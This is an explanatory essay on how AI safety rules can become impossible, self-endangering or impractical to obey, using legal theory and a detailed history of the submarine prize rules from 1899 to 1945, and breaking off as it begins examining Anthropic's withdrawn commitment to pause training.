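# Designing AI safety rules that stay feasible to obey as capabilities change

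## What makes a rule feasible to obey

An AI safety rule is feasible if those it binds can obey it with means they have or can get, and without ruining themselves. AI safety rules are laws, treaty terms, technical standards or company policies that limit how people build or use artificial intelligence, in order to prevent serious harm. Each rests on assumptions about what a machine can do, how quickly a person can check its work, and how much a competitor would gain by ignoring the rule. If technology changes faster than the rule's wording, people who are willing to obey may find that they cannot, or that obeying would ruin them.

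Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, reviewed attempts to limit weapons from antiquity to the present and found that success depends partly on states' ability to comply. They give the early twentieth-century limits on submarines and aerial bombing as examples where this ability was missing. States held back at first, but stopped doing so once they found in wartime how hard the limits were to keep. Among AI companies, Anthropic made and later dropped a promise to pause its own work in certain circumstances, though it is less clear whether that promise failed for the same reason.

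### The technology under the rules

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time, so a model that qualified three years ago may be unremarkable now. Developers train a model by using software to adjust a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model does well on its training material. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes. Some laws set a compute threshold, which is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. Compute thresholds are attractive because a developer can estimate a model's training compute before the model exists.

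Compute is only a stand-in for danger, though. A capability threshold is a more direct measure. It is a level of dangerous ability in a model, such as giving a novice real help towards a biological weapon, at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a model, such as filters that block misuse and protection of the weights against theft. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. Anthropic first published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023.

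METR, an organisation that tests AI models, timed skilled people on software tasks and then gave the same kinds of task to models released since 2019. In March 2025 it reported that the length of task models could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, had doubled about every seven months. At that rate, task length grows roughly elevenfold in two years, which is not long for negotiating a treaty or passing a major statute.

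### The parts of a rule

Whether anyone can obey a rule is easier to judge once the rule is separated into its parts. Under one hypothetical rule, a developer whose model can help a novice make a dangerous virus must protect the model's weights against theft by organised criminals, or pay a fine. The developer is the party the rule binds. The model's ability to help the novice is the trigger, the fact that makes the rule apply. Protecting the weights is the duty, and the fine is the consequence of failing to do so.

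Technical change can damage any of these parts separately. Thieves may become so capable that no security on the market keeps them out, which makes the duty impossible to meet. The tests for dangerous ability may stop giving clear results, which breaks the trigger, because a developer who can't tell whether the rule applies can't follow it, however good its security is. If small firms learn to build the same model and the rule binds only large ones, the large firms can still comply, but the virus risk now comes from firms the rule doesn't cover. A fine that once deterred developers may become too small to matter to them. Only the first two problems make the rule infeasible, and the other two need a different repair.

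### Three ways obedience fails

A rule is *impossible* to obey when no method exists for doing what it requires. For example, a regulation might require every car to carry a part that no factory makes any more. A duty to prove that a frontier model will never give a harmful answer is also impossible, because nobody has a method that covers every possible input. Whether a rule is impossible can change over time. Research can supply a missing method, and technology can make a duty impossible by removing an advantage that the duty depends on.

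A rule can also be possible to obey and still expose those who obey it to serious harm from rivals or adversaries. This is *self-endangering compliance*. A shop that must publish its prices a day ahead will lose its customers to a shop across the road that need not. The standard example in AI is a developer that must stop work while its competitors carry on. The feasibility of such a rule depends on other people's conduct, so it can be easy to follow one year and ruinous the next, even if what it physically requires stays the same. For this reason, Scharre and Lamberth put reciprocity at the centre of restraint in war. In their account, armies in the heat of battle are restrained by fear of the enemy's reprisal rather than by international disapproval.

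Finally, a rule is *impractical* when a method for obeying it exists but takes too long, costs too much or has to be applied too many times. A restaurant could, in principle, have an inspector taste every plate before it leaves the kitchen. A software company could have an engineer read every line that its AI systems write, which would be easy for the first hundred lines but would get harder as the volume grew. Rules tend to become impractical gradually, often without anyone saying so, as the people doing the checks become less thorough.

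These categories overlap. A slow duty becomes self-endangering if a competitor can use the delay, and a duty that is impractical for a small company may be routine for a large one. They are worth separating because they call for different remedies. Hiring more staff will not help if no one knows how to perform the duty, nor will better technology if the obstacle is that a developer's rivals have not agreed to anything.

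### Two conditions that look similar

Some rules remain easy to obey but no longer do any good. This can happen to a compute threshold if developers learn to build dangerous models with less compute, because they can then comply with the rule while building those models below the threshold. Relaxing the rule to make it more feasible would not fix this problem.

Other rules are feasible and useful, but people would rather not obey them. A driver who speeds because the fine is small could have obeyed the limit. Sean Watts, a law professor at the US Military Academy, describes the equivalent among states in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Making and Shaping LOAC Volume* (2024), a series on how states make the law of armed conflict. He borrows the term "efficient breach" from contract law for a violation that burdens the violator less than compliance would. He distinguishes this from neglect,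 where a state fails to organise itself. Neither kind of breach is strong evidence of whether the state still accepts the rule.

An observer cannot tell these conditions apart just by seeing that people are breaking a rule. Telling them apart mostly takes evidence about who complies, when they stop complying, and what happens to those who continue to comply.

| Condition | Evidence that points to it |
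|---|---|
| Impossible | Willing parties with ample money try and fail; specialists cannot name a method; even those who would profit from showing that it can be done do not manage it |
| Self-endangering | Parties comply while their rivals do and stop soon after their rivals stop; those who kept obeying suffered losses that an outsider can document |
| Impractical | Compliance falls as volume rises; backlogs grow; checks become shorter and find less; parties with more staff hold out longer |
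| Feasible but useless | Compliance is high and the harm continues, or the harm has gone for some unrelated reason |
| Feasible but unwelcome | Similar parties comply at a bearable cost; compliance improves when inspections or penalties do; violators hide what they are doing |

The hardest distinction is between a party that would endanger itself by complying and one that is merely unwilling to comply. Almost any company can describe a lost sale as a threat to its survival, and almost any government can describe an inconvenience as a threat to security. Deciding what counts as "a cost they can survive" requires judging its size, and the party best placed to judge has an interest in the answer. Documents from before the breach are stronger evidence than explanations given afterward, as is a record that the party asked for an amendment while still complying.

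The opposite bias is easier to overlook. Watts, at the Lieber Institute, points out that campaigns to reform the law of war show the victims of rules that are too weak, but seldom the combatants who strain or die trying to follow an unrealistic rule. Missions that failed because of a legal restraint are also hard to identify. If that is right, the public record will contain many false pleas of infeasibility and omit some true ones.

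Research on arms control also considers unwillingness, but under the name "desirability". Scharre and Lamberth divide the causes of successful arms control into desirability, which weighs a weapon's military value against its perceived horribleness, and feasibility. Their broad definition of feasibility includes how clearly the agreement states what it permits, whether states can comply, whether they can verify that others comply, and how many states must cooperate. Here, feasibility means only the capacity to comply, and a capacity that nobody can safely exercise does not count.

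### Fuller on commanding the impossible

The best-known argument that infeasible rules are defective as law comes from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), he asked what law must be like to work as law at all, regardless of whether its aims are just. He answered with eight principles, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Law* describes as a procedural morality. Laws should be general, public, prospective, clear, free of contradiction, possible to obey and reasonably constant, and officials should act in accordance with them.

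Fuller introduced the principles through a story about a king, Rex, who sets out to reform his country's law and fails in eight different ways. At one point the angry king tightens every duty in his code, cutting the time subjects have to answer a royal summons from ten days to ten seconds. The petitions that follow quote the line "To command what cannot be done is not to make law", which INFLIBNET's *Lon L. Fuller*, an Indian university course text, identifies as the heart of the principle.

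Fuller thought law guides people by giving them rules they can plan their conduct around. A command that nobody can follow gives no guidance, because careful and careless people break it alike. He considered the reply that an excessive demand might still spur people on, as when a teacher asks pupils for more than they can manage. He answered that a teacher can praise partial success, but an official with an impossible law must either punish people who could not have complied or ignore the violations, which weakens respect for the law in general. Fuller held that a system that fails totally on any one of the eight principles does not deserve to be called a legal system. He also admitted that no sharp line divides the impossible from the extremely difficult, so his argument also applies, with less force, to impractical rules.

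Fuller saw a related problem in strict liability, which holds a person liable for a result whatever care she took and whatever she could have known. He thought this came close to demanding the impossible, though he was readier to accept it for hazardous activities such as blasting, provided that the law specified them in advance. Gardner (2014), in *Some Rule-of-Law Anxieties about Strict Liability in Private Law*, calls the charge of impossibility a slip, because people can nearly always avoid the result. The person whose explosion injured someone could have bought less dynamite, and the driver caught by a new no-parking sign could have chosen another street. But neither could have taken any step that would *make sure* of staying within the law.

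Gardner's correction applies to AI as well as to dynamite. A developer that must never release a model which later helps a criminal may well comply for years by luck, but it cannot know on the day of release that it is complying. The duty is possible to obey, but it gives the developer little to act on. Gardner thinks this counts against a rule, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who valued law as a system that lets people foresee the consequences of their choices. But he gives this objection less weight in private law, where one person sues another. There the loss has already happened and somebody must bear it, so protecting the defendant leaves more of the loss with the injured person. Similarly, relaxing an AI rule because developers find it hard to meet leaves the risk in place and makes other people bear more of it.

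Two of Fuller's principles, that laws should be possible to obey and that they should not change too often, conflict when technology moves quickly. Rex's next mistake is to amend his code so often that nobody can keep up with it. A legislator who revises each duty as soon as it becomes infeasible may produce a law that people can obey on any given day but that is too unstable to plan around. Fuller suggested a middle course between too much change and none, but gave no formula for finding it.

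### What treaty law does with a rule that no longer fits

Between states, the main text is the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets a party out of a treaty only in narrow circumstances. Article 61, on impossibility of performance, lets a party leave only when something indispensable for carrying out the treaty has permanently disappeared or been destroyed. The usual examples are an island that sinks or a river that dries up. If the impossibility is temporary, the party may only suspend the treaty. A party that caused the impossibility through its own breach cannot rely on the article.

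Article 62 covers a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee it, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. The Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62* calls this a well-established rule of customary law, which binds states independently of the convention, but one for exceptional cases only.

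Hungary invoked both articles before the International Court of Justice after abandoning a dam project on the Danube that it had agreed with Czechoslovakia in 1977. The court rejected both pleas in 1997. On impossibility, the judges noted that the conference that adopted the convention had considered covering states that could not pay because of serious financial difficulties, but had kept the narrower wording. On changed circumstances, Hungary cited the project's falling profitability and new environmental knowledge, among other things, but the court did not think these transformed the remaining obligations radically enough. It added that the two countries could have adjusted the project under the treaty's own clauses.

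An AI treaty would fare no better under these articles. Impracticality is close to the case the conference declined to include, and progress in AI is hard to present as unforeseen because everyone who signs an AI treaty knows that models will improve.

When complying with a rule would endanger the party that complies, the closest remedy is Article 60, on material breach, in the convention text reproduced by AALCO, an intergovernmental legal body of Asian and African states. If one party to a multilateral treaty commits a serious breach, another party may suspend its own obligations, provided the treaty is of a kind where one breach radically changes everyone's position. Disarmament treaties are the obvious candidates. But the article covers only breaches by parties to the treaty, so a party cannot invoke it against a rival that never signed.

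Rules can also lapse through long disuse, called desuetude, without anyone using these exits. Neither the Vienna Convention nor the statute of the International Court of Justice expressly recognises desuetude, though the court's decisions have acknowledged the idea. Watts, at the Lieber Institute, identifies several possible cases in the law of war. A 1907 convention requires neutral states to intern foreign troops who enter their territory, but few have ever done so, and belligerents' troops now pass through neutral countries freely. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 require warring states to accept neutral supervisors of their conduct, called "protecting powers", but states have reportedly used them in only five conflicts since. To identify desuetude, Watts looks for deliberate, repeated and widespread violations that other states do not condemn.

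Desuetude in his account concerns states that remain fully capable of performing the obligation, so strictly it applies to useless and unwelcome rules rather than infeasible ones. In practice an infeasible rule can end the same way, because formal repeal needs a diplomatic conference and hardly anyone campaigns for one. The text then stays on the books, and a conscientious party has no reliable way to learn that it is the only one still obeying.

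### How technology wears law down

Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI and international law, describes a wider process that includes individual rules becoming infeasible. In *International Law Does Not Compute* (2019), he distinguishes between a direct effect of new technology, which creates things or enables conduct that existing law did not anticipate, and an indirect effect, which changes what people want or stand to gain. He identifies three possible results for international law. Under *development*, states patch the rules. Under *displacement*, something else takes over law's role. Under *destruction*, the rules erode because the gaps are hard to patch and powerful states see less reason to take part or comply.

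Maas (2021), in *AI, Governance Displacement, and the (De)Fragmentation of International Law*, describes three routes to displacement. Machines could help to write rules and settle disputes, they could take over monitoring and enforcement, or new ways of controlling behaviour could replace international law altogether. Automated monitoring could make some impractical duties practical again. In his 2019 article, Maas thought a general shift to automated international law unlikely. He thought patching could in principle deal with many of the problems, but that in practice AI would still be destructive to key areas of law. These are a legal scholar's forecasts, based more on the history of earlier technologies than on any measured decline in compliance with AI rules. His later book, *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (Institute for Law & AI), concludes that many approaches to governing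 AI will be too static unless they adapt.

Someone drafting a rule is more likely to miss the indirect effect of a capability change, which is that obeying the rule can put a developer at a greater competitive disadvantage. An engineer can check whether a duty is technically possible and how many hours it takes. A duty to share safety research with competitors, or to delay a release by three months, will pass that check in a year when neither does much harm to the developer's business. If the value of a three-month lead then rises tenfold, the duty will still pass, even though obeying it may put the developer out of business.

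## Diagnosing a collapse: the rules for submarines, 1899 to 1945

The rules for submarines collapsed in the First World War. The naval powers readopted them in nearly the same words, and the rules collapsed again in the Second World War. Few failures of a rule have left so much evidence, including conference minutes, operational orders and the record of a criminal trial. A diagnosis can examine five things in turn: the assumptions behind the rule, what changed, how adversaries benefited when the other side obeyed, how the first breaches occurred, and what happened to the text afterward.

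### What prize law took for granted

Prize law is the set of customary rules for capturing merchant ships in war. Robertson's *U.S. Policy on Targeting Enemy Merchant Shipping* summarises the traditional position. A warship may sink an enemy warship without warning, but it may only seize a merchant ship, which is a civilian object with a civilian crew even under the enemy's flag. The captor stops the ship, sends a party across to examine its papers and cargo ("visit and search"), and puts some of its own sailors aboard to take it to port, where a prize court rules on the capture. The captor may sink the ship only in special circumstances, and only after moving the passengers, crew and papers to a place of safety.

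A cruiser could do all this easily. It had the speed to catch a merchant ship, guns that made resistance pointless, several hundred men who could supply a prize crew, and space for prisoners. In the autumn of 1914 the German cruiser *Emden* captured about two dozen merchant ships in and around the Indian Ocean and sent their crews to port in vessels it had spared for that purpose.

The procedure worked because a warship was far stronger at close range than any ship it stopped, and could usually finish before help arrived. The law did not mention these conditions, since nearly every warship met them.

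### What the submarine changed

Governments first debated the submarine at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, when it was almost untried. Russia proposed a ban. Mallison's *Claims Concerning Lawful Combatants* records that five states voted in favour with unspecified reservations, five voted in favour if everyone agreed, nine voted against and three abstained. The smaller navies mostly wanted to keep a cheap means of defence, which the Dutch delegate called "the weapon of the weak". John Hay, the American secretary of state, had already warned his delegation that one powerful dissenter could make such an agreement worthless.

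Navies at the time expected submarines to attack warships. The submarine of both world wars was essentially a surface torpedo boat that could hide under water for a while. Mallison's *Submarine Warfare and International Law* gives its limits. Most oceangoing submarines of the First World War could make ten to fourteen knots on the surface. A German submarine could travel under water at about five knots for 24 to 32 hours before its batteries ran down. A destroyer could make 28 to 30 knots.

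To summon a merchant ship, a submarine had to surface and give up concealment, its only real protection. A single shell could leave it unable to dive, and a merchant ship could sink it by ramming. It needed nearly all of its few dozen men to operate, so it could not spare a prize crew and usually sank the ships it captured. It also had no room for the people from the merchant ship, so it left them in their lifeboats wherever it had stopped them.

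### How obedience became a weakness

Britain began mounting guns on some merchant ships before the war. In February 1915 the Admiralty, which ran the navy, told merchant captains to steer straight at any submarine that surfaced close ahead with hostile intent. Captain Charles Fryatt of the steamer *Brussels* tried to ram one the following month. The Germans later captured him, court-martialled him and shot him as a civilian who had attacked a warship. Fryatt's ship was unarmed, but he was following his government's instructions, so his case already blurred the distinction between a merchant ship and a combatant.

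Britain also sent out decoys, known as Q-ships, which looked like freighters but carried hidden guns and naval crews. Mallison describes a submarine that attempted visit and search against one as nearly helpless. A U-boat commander could not tell a Q-ship from a real freighter through his periscope. He had to surface to find out, and the Q-ship's crew was waiting for him to do so. The tactic was therefore much more dangerous to commanders who obeyed the law than to those who fired a torpedo from under water and left.

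Even the United States, which insisted that submarines follow prize law, admitted in 1916 that armed merchant ships left submarines under restrictions that "did not seem just or reasonable" (Wilson, *The Submarine and Place of Safety*, 1941).

### The first breaches, 1914 to 1917

At first the German navy obeyed the rules. On 20 October 1914 the submarine U-17 stopped the British steamer *Glitra* off the coast of Norway, sent men to examine her papers, and sank her after the crew had got into the lifeboats. Within a week another U-boat torpedoed the French steamer *Amiral Ganteaume* without warning while she was carrying refugees. Naval officers pressed for a regular campaign against shipping in response to the British blockade. The chancellor opposed it because he expected neutral countries to react badly, but the navy got its way early in 1915.

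On 4 February 1915 Germany declared the waters around Britain and Ireland a war zone. It said it would sink enemy merchant ships there and could not promise to save the people aboard. On 7 May a U-boat torpedoed the liner *Lusitania* and killed 1,198 people (Christopher Hart and David Wallace, *The Silent Service*, Lieber Institute, 2025). American protests led Germany to restrict the campaign in stages, and in May 1916 it promised to follow the prize rules again.

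In the last months of 1916, U-boats operating mostly under those rules sank more than 300,000 tons of shipping a month. Germany dropped the restrictions on 1 February 1917. In April sinkings passed 800,000 tons, and the United States entered the war. Mallison says the U-boats brought Britain to the brink of defeat before convoys and a huge anti-submarine effort stopped them. In November 1917 Britain was using 277 destroyers and 849 trawlers, along with many other craft, against about 178 submarines.

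### Why the powers wrote the same rule again

At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, Britain proposed abolishing submarines. Lord Lee, the minister in charge of the navy, told the other delegations that submarines had sunk over 12 million tons of shipping and killed 20,000 noncombatants, and that their construction left them unable to rescue "even women and children". He offered to scrap Britain's fleet of 100 submarines, the largest in the world, if the others scrapped theirs. According to Mallison, France, Italy, Japan and the United States all condemned Germany's methods but refused to give up submarines. The French admiral de Bon called the submarine a cheap weapon for countries without a large navy. He conceded that lawful submarine warfare would have sunk fewer ships, but said it would still have sunk some.

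Britain's humanitarian case also served its own interests. The Naval Submarine League quotes the British director of naval intelligence, who wrote in 1927 that Britain had "more to fear from submarines than has any other power".

The other option was to let submarines fight only warships. The American delegate Elihu Root drafted a treaty to do this, and all five powers signed it in 1922. In Article 4, which Robertson reprints, they recognised the "practical impossibility" of using submarines as commerce destroyers without violating the rules that protect civilians, and accepted a complete ban on that use. Another article made anyone who broke the rules on merchant ships liable to trial as if for piracy. France declined to ratify the treaty, and it never came into force.

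By the London conference of 1930, the United States had changed its mind and joined Britain in asking for submarines to be abolished. Henry Stimson, the secretary of state, warned that a country using submarines in a future war would face a "perhaps irresistible temptation" to use them in whatever way was most effective at the time. France replied that particular users were at fault, and that submarines were becoming better able to follow the rules for surface ships. Japan wanted submarines to protect its scattered islands. The conference dropped both the ban on commerce raiding and the piracy clause, and put the old prize rule into Article 22 of the London Naval Treaty. According to the Nuremberg transcript held by the Nuremberg Trials Project, Germany's defence counsel stressed the lack of penalties and argued that the powers had evidently concluded that criminal law could not solve the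 problems of naval warfare.

Under the old rule, no country had to give anything up in peacetime. Britain got a statement of the law it wanted, and France and Japan kept their submarines. The rule also left open the hardest question, which was what counted as a merchant ship. In 1922 the Italian delegate, Senator Schanzer, had asked for a definition. Root answered that no term in international law was better understood, and that defining it would only weaken it. Yet the naval limitation treaty from the same conference allowed countries to strengthen merchant ships' decks in peacetime so that the ships could carry guns in war.

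Support for the rule then widened. In June 1935, the British navy minister told Parliament that Germany would accept its terms "irrespective of whether they are adhered to by all other Powers" (Hansard, 1935). That month Britain also agreed to let Germany have submarines again, which the Treaty of Versailles had forbidden. Most of the London treaty expired at the end of 1936, but Article 22 remained in force indefinitely. A separate agreement of 6 November 1936, usually called the London Protocol, opened the same text to all countries. Germany joined on 23 November, and by 1939 the Protocol had 48 parties.

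Enforcement worked once, in 1937, when submarines were sinking neutral merchant ships without warning during the Spanish Civil War. Nine states agreed at Nyon to counter-attack such submarines and destroy them if possible, and the attacks soon fell off. But Italy was operating the submarines in secret and was not fighting for its survival, and the neutrals it attacked had strong navies nearby.

### Article 22, phrase by phrase

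Under Article 22, submarines must follow the same rules as surface vessels, and a warship "may not sink or render incapable of navigation a merchant vessel" before moving the people aboard to safety, unless that vessel persistently refuses to stop or actively resists a search. The phrases below failed in different ways.

| Words of Article 22 | What a submarine had to do | How the duty failed |
|---|---|---|
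| "duly summoned" | Surface near the ship and order it to stop | Self-endangering: the ship might shoot, ram, or radio for help |
| "visit or search" | Wait on the surface while men crossed in a small boat | Self-endangering, and more so once aircraft patrolled the sea |
| "a merchant vessel" | Tell a merchant ship from a decoy or naval auxiliary | Unclear trigger: a commander often could not tell without surfacing |
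| "in a place of safety" | Find a shore, or another ship, to receive everyone aboard | Impossible on most of the open ocean |

The last phrase was so demanding because the next sentence says that lifeboats do not count as a place of safety unless the weather and sea allow it and either land is near or another ship can take the people aboard. The sinking of the *Glitra*, close to Norway, could have met that test, but a sinking in the middle of the Atlantic normally could not. Wilson thought that even the deck of the attacking warship would fail it, and that a submarine would hardly do better. He proposed a more workable test, that the people's lives should be at no greater risk than before the attack.

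A commander could always act lawfully, however, by leaving the merchant ship alone. The 1922 treaty had expressly required a submarine that could not follow the rules to let the ship "proceed unmolested". The rules made it impossible to lawfully sink ships far from land. This was a minor loss for a country with a large surface fleet, but a country that could reach enemy trade only by submarine had to give up its campaign to obey, and so put itself in danger.

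The wording was also too permissive in places. A critic writing for the U.S. Naval Institute in 1932 complained that a submarine could now legally torpedo a merchant ship that merely ran away, whatever happened to the people on board. The text also left out guns on merchant ships, radio reports, convoys and war zones, though all had been prominent in the war that prompted it.

### The second collapse, 1939 to 1942

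Both sides prepared for the rules to be obeyed and for them to be broken. In 1938 Britain gave its merchant captains a handbook that allowed them to fire first if the enemy adopted a policy of sinking ships without warning. Mallison and Mallison report in *The Naval Practices of Belligerents in World War II* that the German navy copied the Protocol into the prize code it issued to submarine commanders.

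When Britain declared war on 3 September 1939, Hitler ordered the U-boats to follow the prize rules. That evening the commander of U-30 torpedoed the liner *Athenia* without warning, apparently mistaking it for an armed ship, and killed more than a hundred people. Hitler responded by forbidding attacks on passenger liners, but Germany soon began to relax the rules. In late September it allowed commanders to sink ships that used their radios after an order to stop, and in early October to attack ships sailing without lights near Britain. By 17 October commanders had orders to attack all enemy merchant ships without warning, which ended about six weeks of official obedience to the prize rules.

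Radio mattered because it took away the time a U-boat needed to follow prize law. Britain had told its merchant ships to report the position of any submarine they sighted, so a U-boat that stopped a ship as the law required might find destroyers or aircraft arriving before it had finished the procedure. On 1 October the Admiralty also announced that it had told merchant ships to ram U-boats if possible. Each government could now describe its own measures as a reprisal for the other's. Robertson notes that governments making this argument were treating the Protocol as law, because a reprisal is an otherwise illegal act that answers an illegal one.

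The United States disregarded the rules from the start of its war with Japan. On 7 December 1941, immediately after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the chief of naval operations ordered the Pacific Fleet to "EXECUTE AGAINST JAPAN UNRESTRICTED AIR AND SUBMARINE WARFARE". At the Washington conference twenty years earlier, the American delegation had read out a report predicting that the people's sense of fair play would bring down any administration that approved such warfare. American submarines sank about 60% of the 9 million tons of merchant shipping that Japan lost.

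On 12 September 1942, south of the equator in the Atlantic, the German submarine U-156 sank the British troopship *Laconia*, which was carrying 1,800 prisoners from Germany's ally Italy. When the submarine's captain, Werner Hartenstein, discovered this, he began a large rescue. He sent an uncoded radio call for help and promised not to attack any ship that came, provided nobody attacked him. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, sent others to assist and asked the Vichy French authorities for ships. On 16 September an American B-24 bomber from Ascension Island found U-156 towing two lifeboats, picking up two more and showing a white flag with a red cross. The crew reported this to their base, were told to attack, and bombed the submarine.

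The next day Dönitz issued the *Laconia* order, which forbade all attempts at rescue, including righting capsized lifeboats and handing over food and water. Mallison and Mallison consider the American attack a war crime on its face and blame it for the order and the deaths that followed. But the bombing probably hardened a practice that already existed. Harbin, in *Sinking the “Fellowship of the Sea”*, quotes Standing Order 154, from early in the war, in which Dönitz had already told commanders not to pick up survivors and to think only of their own boat and its next success. The bombing is still very strong evidence about feasibility, because the rescuers had announced themselves, displayed a protective emblem and were saving people from the other side, yet were attacked within four days.

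### What the Nuremberg judges excused

After the war, the International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg tried Dönitz, who had also headed the German navy and succeeded Hitler as head of state. He was charged with planning and waging aggressive war, and with waging unrestricted submarine warfare contrary to the 1936 Protocol.

The judges declined to convict him for attacks on British armed merchant ships. They reasoned that Britain had armed the ships, often escorted them in convoy, told them to ram submarines and ordered them to report sightings, "thus integrating merchant vessels into the warning network of naval intelligence". In effect, the ships had lost the status that brought them under the rule. The judges did convict him over neutral ships that U-boats had sunk without warning in declared operational zones. They pointed out that the states that wrote the Protocol had known about such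 zones from the previous war and had made no exception for them.

They also found that he had breached the duty of rescue. The defence argued that aircraft had made rescue impossible. The judges replied that, even if so, a commander who could not rescue had to let the ship pass. They did not find him guilty of commanding the killing of survivors in the *Laconia* order, but they said the order's ambiguity deserved the strongest censure.

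The tribunal sentenced Dönitz to ten years in prison, but said it had not based the sentence on his breaches of submarine law, for two main reasons. In May 1940 Britain had ordered its own forces to sink ships on sight in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. And Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the US Pacific Fleet, stated in written answers that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare from its first day in the war. The tribunal excused the attacks on armed ships, and it left the other breaches unpunished without excusing them.

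Nimitz's answers don't quite prove that the law itself was impractical, as Harbin claims. Nimitz said that American submarines did not rescue survivors if doing so meant undue additional danger or would stop the submarine from carrying out its further mission. Obeying the law would have endangered the submarine in the first case, but the second includes many cases where rescue would only have been inconvenient, and a conflict with a government's other plans does not prove that a duty is infeasible.

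Mallison and Mallison criticize the judgment on different grounds, arguing that by the middle of the war there were hardly any true neutrals in the Atlantic zones because Britain forced neutral ships into its service. Under the "ship warrant" scheme, a ship without British papers could get no facilities in any British Commonwealth port. This is a serious argument for neutral ships that sailed in British convoys. But the scheme began only in the summer of 1940, and U-boats had been sinking neutral ships since autumn 1939.

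### Did technology break the rule?

A rival explanation is that the rule collapsed because of strategy and British countermeasures, and that the submarine's construction was an excuse. The international lawyer Julius Stone, whom Robertson quotes, thought it futile for countries whose surface fleets could destroy enemy trade to expect weaker navies to spare theirs. If Stone was right, Germany would have attacked British shipping without warning whatever kind of vessel it had.

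The figures for late 1916 support this view. U-boats that mostly obeyed the prize rules were still sinking more than 300,000 tons a month, so obedience was possible and still effective. German planners wanted about twice as much because they calculated that losses on that scale would force Britain to give in within months. The American decision in 1941 also supports this view, since no American submarine had suffered in that war from trying to obey the rule. Robertson records that surface ships and aircraft on both sides also attacked merchant ships without warning, which the special features of submarines cannot explain. However, radio and air patrols made it dangerous for surface raiders, too, to linger beside a captured ship.

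Several facts support the opposite conclusion. The *Emden* served in the same navy as the U-boats, in the same months and under the same law, but the cruiser could obey with less difficulty than the submarines could. Arming merchant ships was effective only because submarines were so easily damaged; a merchant ship's gun would hardly have troubled a cruiser. The place-of-safety clause would have been unworkable in mid-ocean even without any British action.

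Statements made before the second collapse are especially valuable evidence. Lord Lee and Stimson both predicted it, but they were arguing for abolition, in which Britain had an obvious interest. Article 4 of the 1922 treaty is better evidence because France and Japan, which both wanted to keep their submarines, also signed it. They had no reason to concede that submarines could not lawfully destroy commerce unless they found it hard to deny.

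Neither explanation is enough alone. The submarine's construction made the rule dangerous to obey, and in mid-ocean it made lawful sinking impossible. British countermeasures, which were partly a response to German breaches, then made obeying the rule much more dangerous. But strategy largely determined when Germany restricted its submarines. It tightened the restrictions when it feared how neutrals would react and loosened them when it thought it could win quickly. If technology had been the only problem, the rule might have survived in a limited form, obeyed near land and in good weather. It could not survive a war in which one side depended on imports by sea and the other could cut them off only with submarines.

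### What became of the text

Nobody repealed the Protocol, and it has no expiry date. The UK government's *Procès-Verbal relating to the Rules of Submarine Warfare*, the official list of its parties, records no withdrawals. Iran was the last state to join before the war, in January 1939. Tonga and Fiji confirmed after independence, in 1971 and 1973, that it still applied to them. Harbin notes that the United States remains bound and that China never signed.

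Lawyers have disagreed about whether the Protocol is still in force. Robertson cites a fellow naval lawyer, Alex Kerr, who called it obsolete and defunct in 1955. Robertson recalls taking the opposite view a year later, because the Nuremberg judges had convicted under the Protocol and only reduced the sentence. The Protocol also has not clearly lapsed through disuse, because the victors condemned Germany's violations even while admitting to the same conduct.

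Practice since 1945 has settled little. Submarines have hardly fought, and Hart and Wallace, in the Lieber Institute's article, count only three sinkings by early 2025, all of warships. In March 2026 an American submarine sank the Iranian frigate *IRIS Dena*. Klein, Purcell and McNally (2026), in *Submarines Cannot Escape the Reach of International Law*, cite that attack as a reason to re-examine the duty to rescue, but a frigate is a warship and the Protocol protects only merchant ships. The nearest test came in the Tanker War of the 1980s, when Iraq attacked ships carrying Iranian oil with aircraft that flew long distances, could not loiter and had no surface vessels in support. Robertson concludes that Iraq's pilots could not have followed the Protocol, if it applied to aircraft at all.

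Military lawyers have kept the old wording of the rule and added to its exceptions. The San Remo Manual, a non-binding restatement of the law of naval warfare from the 1990s, repeats that submarines must follow the rules for surface ships. The US Navy's handbook for commanders does too, but it lists circumstances in which a submarine may attack a merchant ship without first moving the people aboard to safety, such as when the ship is sailing in an enemy convoy, carries more weapons than it needs for defence against pirates or terrorists, or helps the enemy's military intelligence. The last exception applies where the enemy has integrated its merchant shipping into its war effort and obeying the Protocol would either put the submarine in imminent danger or prevent it from completing its mission. That exception would have covered most of the submarine war of 1939 to 1945, according to the tribunal's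 account of British shipping and Nimitz's account of American practice.

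## Diagnosing an AI case: Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic made its promise to pause AI training in September 2023 and withdrew it in February 2026, apparently without ever having had to stop work under it. Navies, by contrast, kept the submarine rules on paper but stopped obeying them. The same five steps of diagnosis apply to Anthropic's case, but the evidence is thinner because most of what outsiders know about the company's reasons comes from the company itself.

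### What the promise took for granted

The RSP began as a set of if-then commitments, according to Anthropic's (2026) announcement of version 3.0. Once a model crossed a capability threshold, Anthropic would have to apply stricter safeguards. Each set of safeguards was numbered as an AI Safety Level (ASL), modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. ASL-2 was for the models Anthropic had at the time. ASL-3 was mainly for models that could help people of modest means and skill make chemical or biological weapons. ASL-4 and above were for models that did not exist yet.

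Anthropic's fallback was to pause if its safeguards were not ready in time. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires" Anthropic to temporarily pause training more powerful models if its scaling (building ever larger models) "outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm until the company had measures to keep the risk acceptable.

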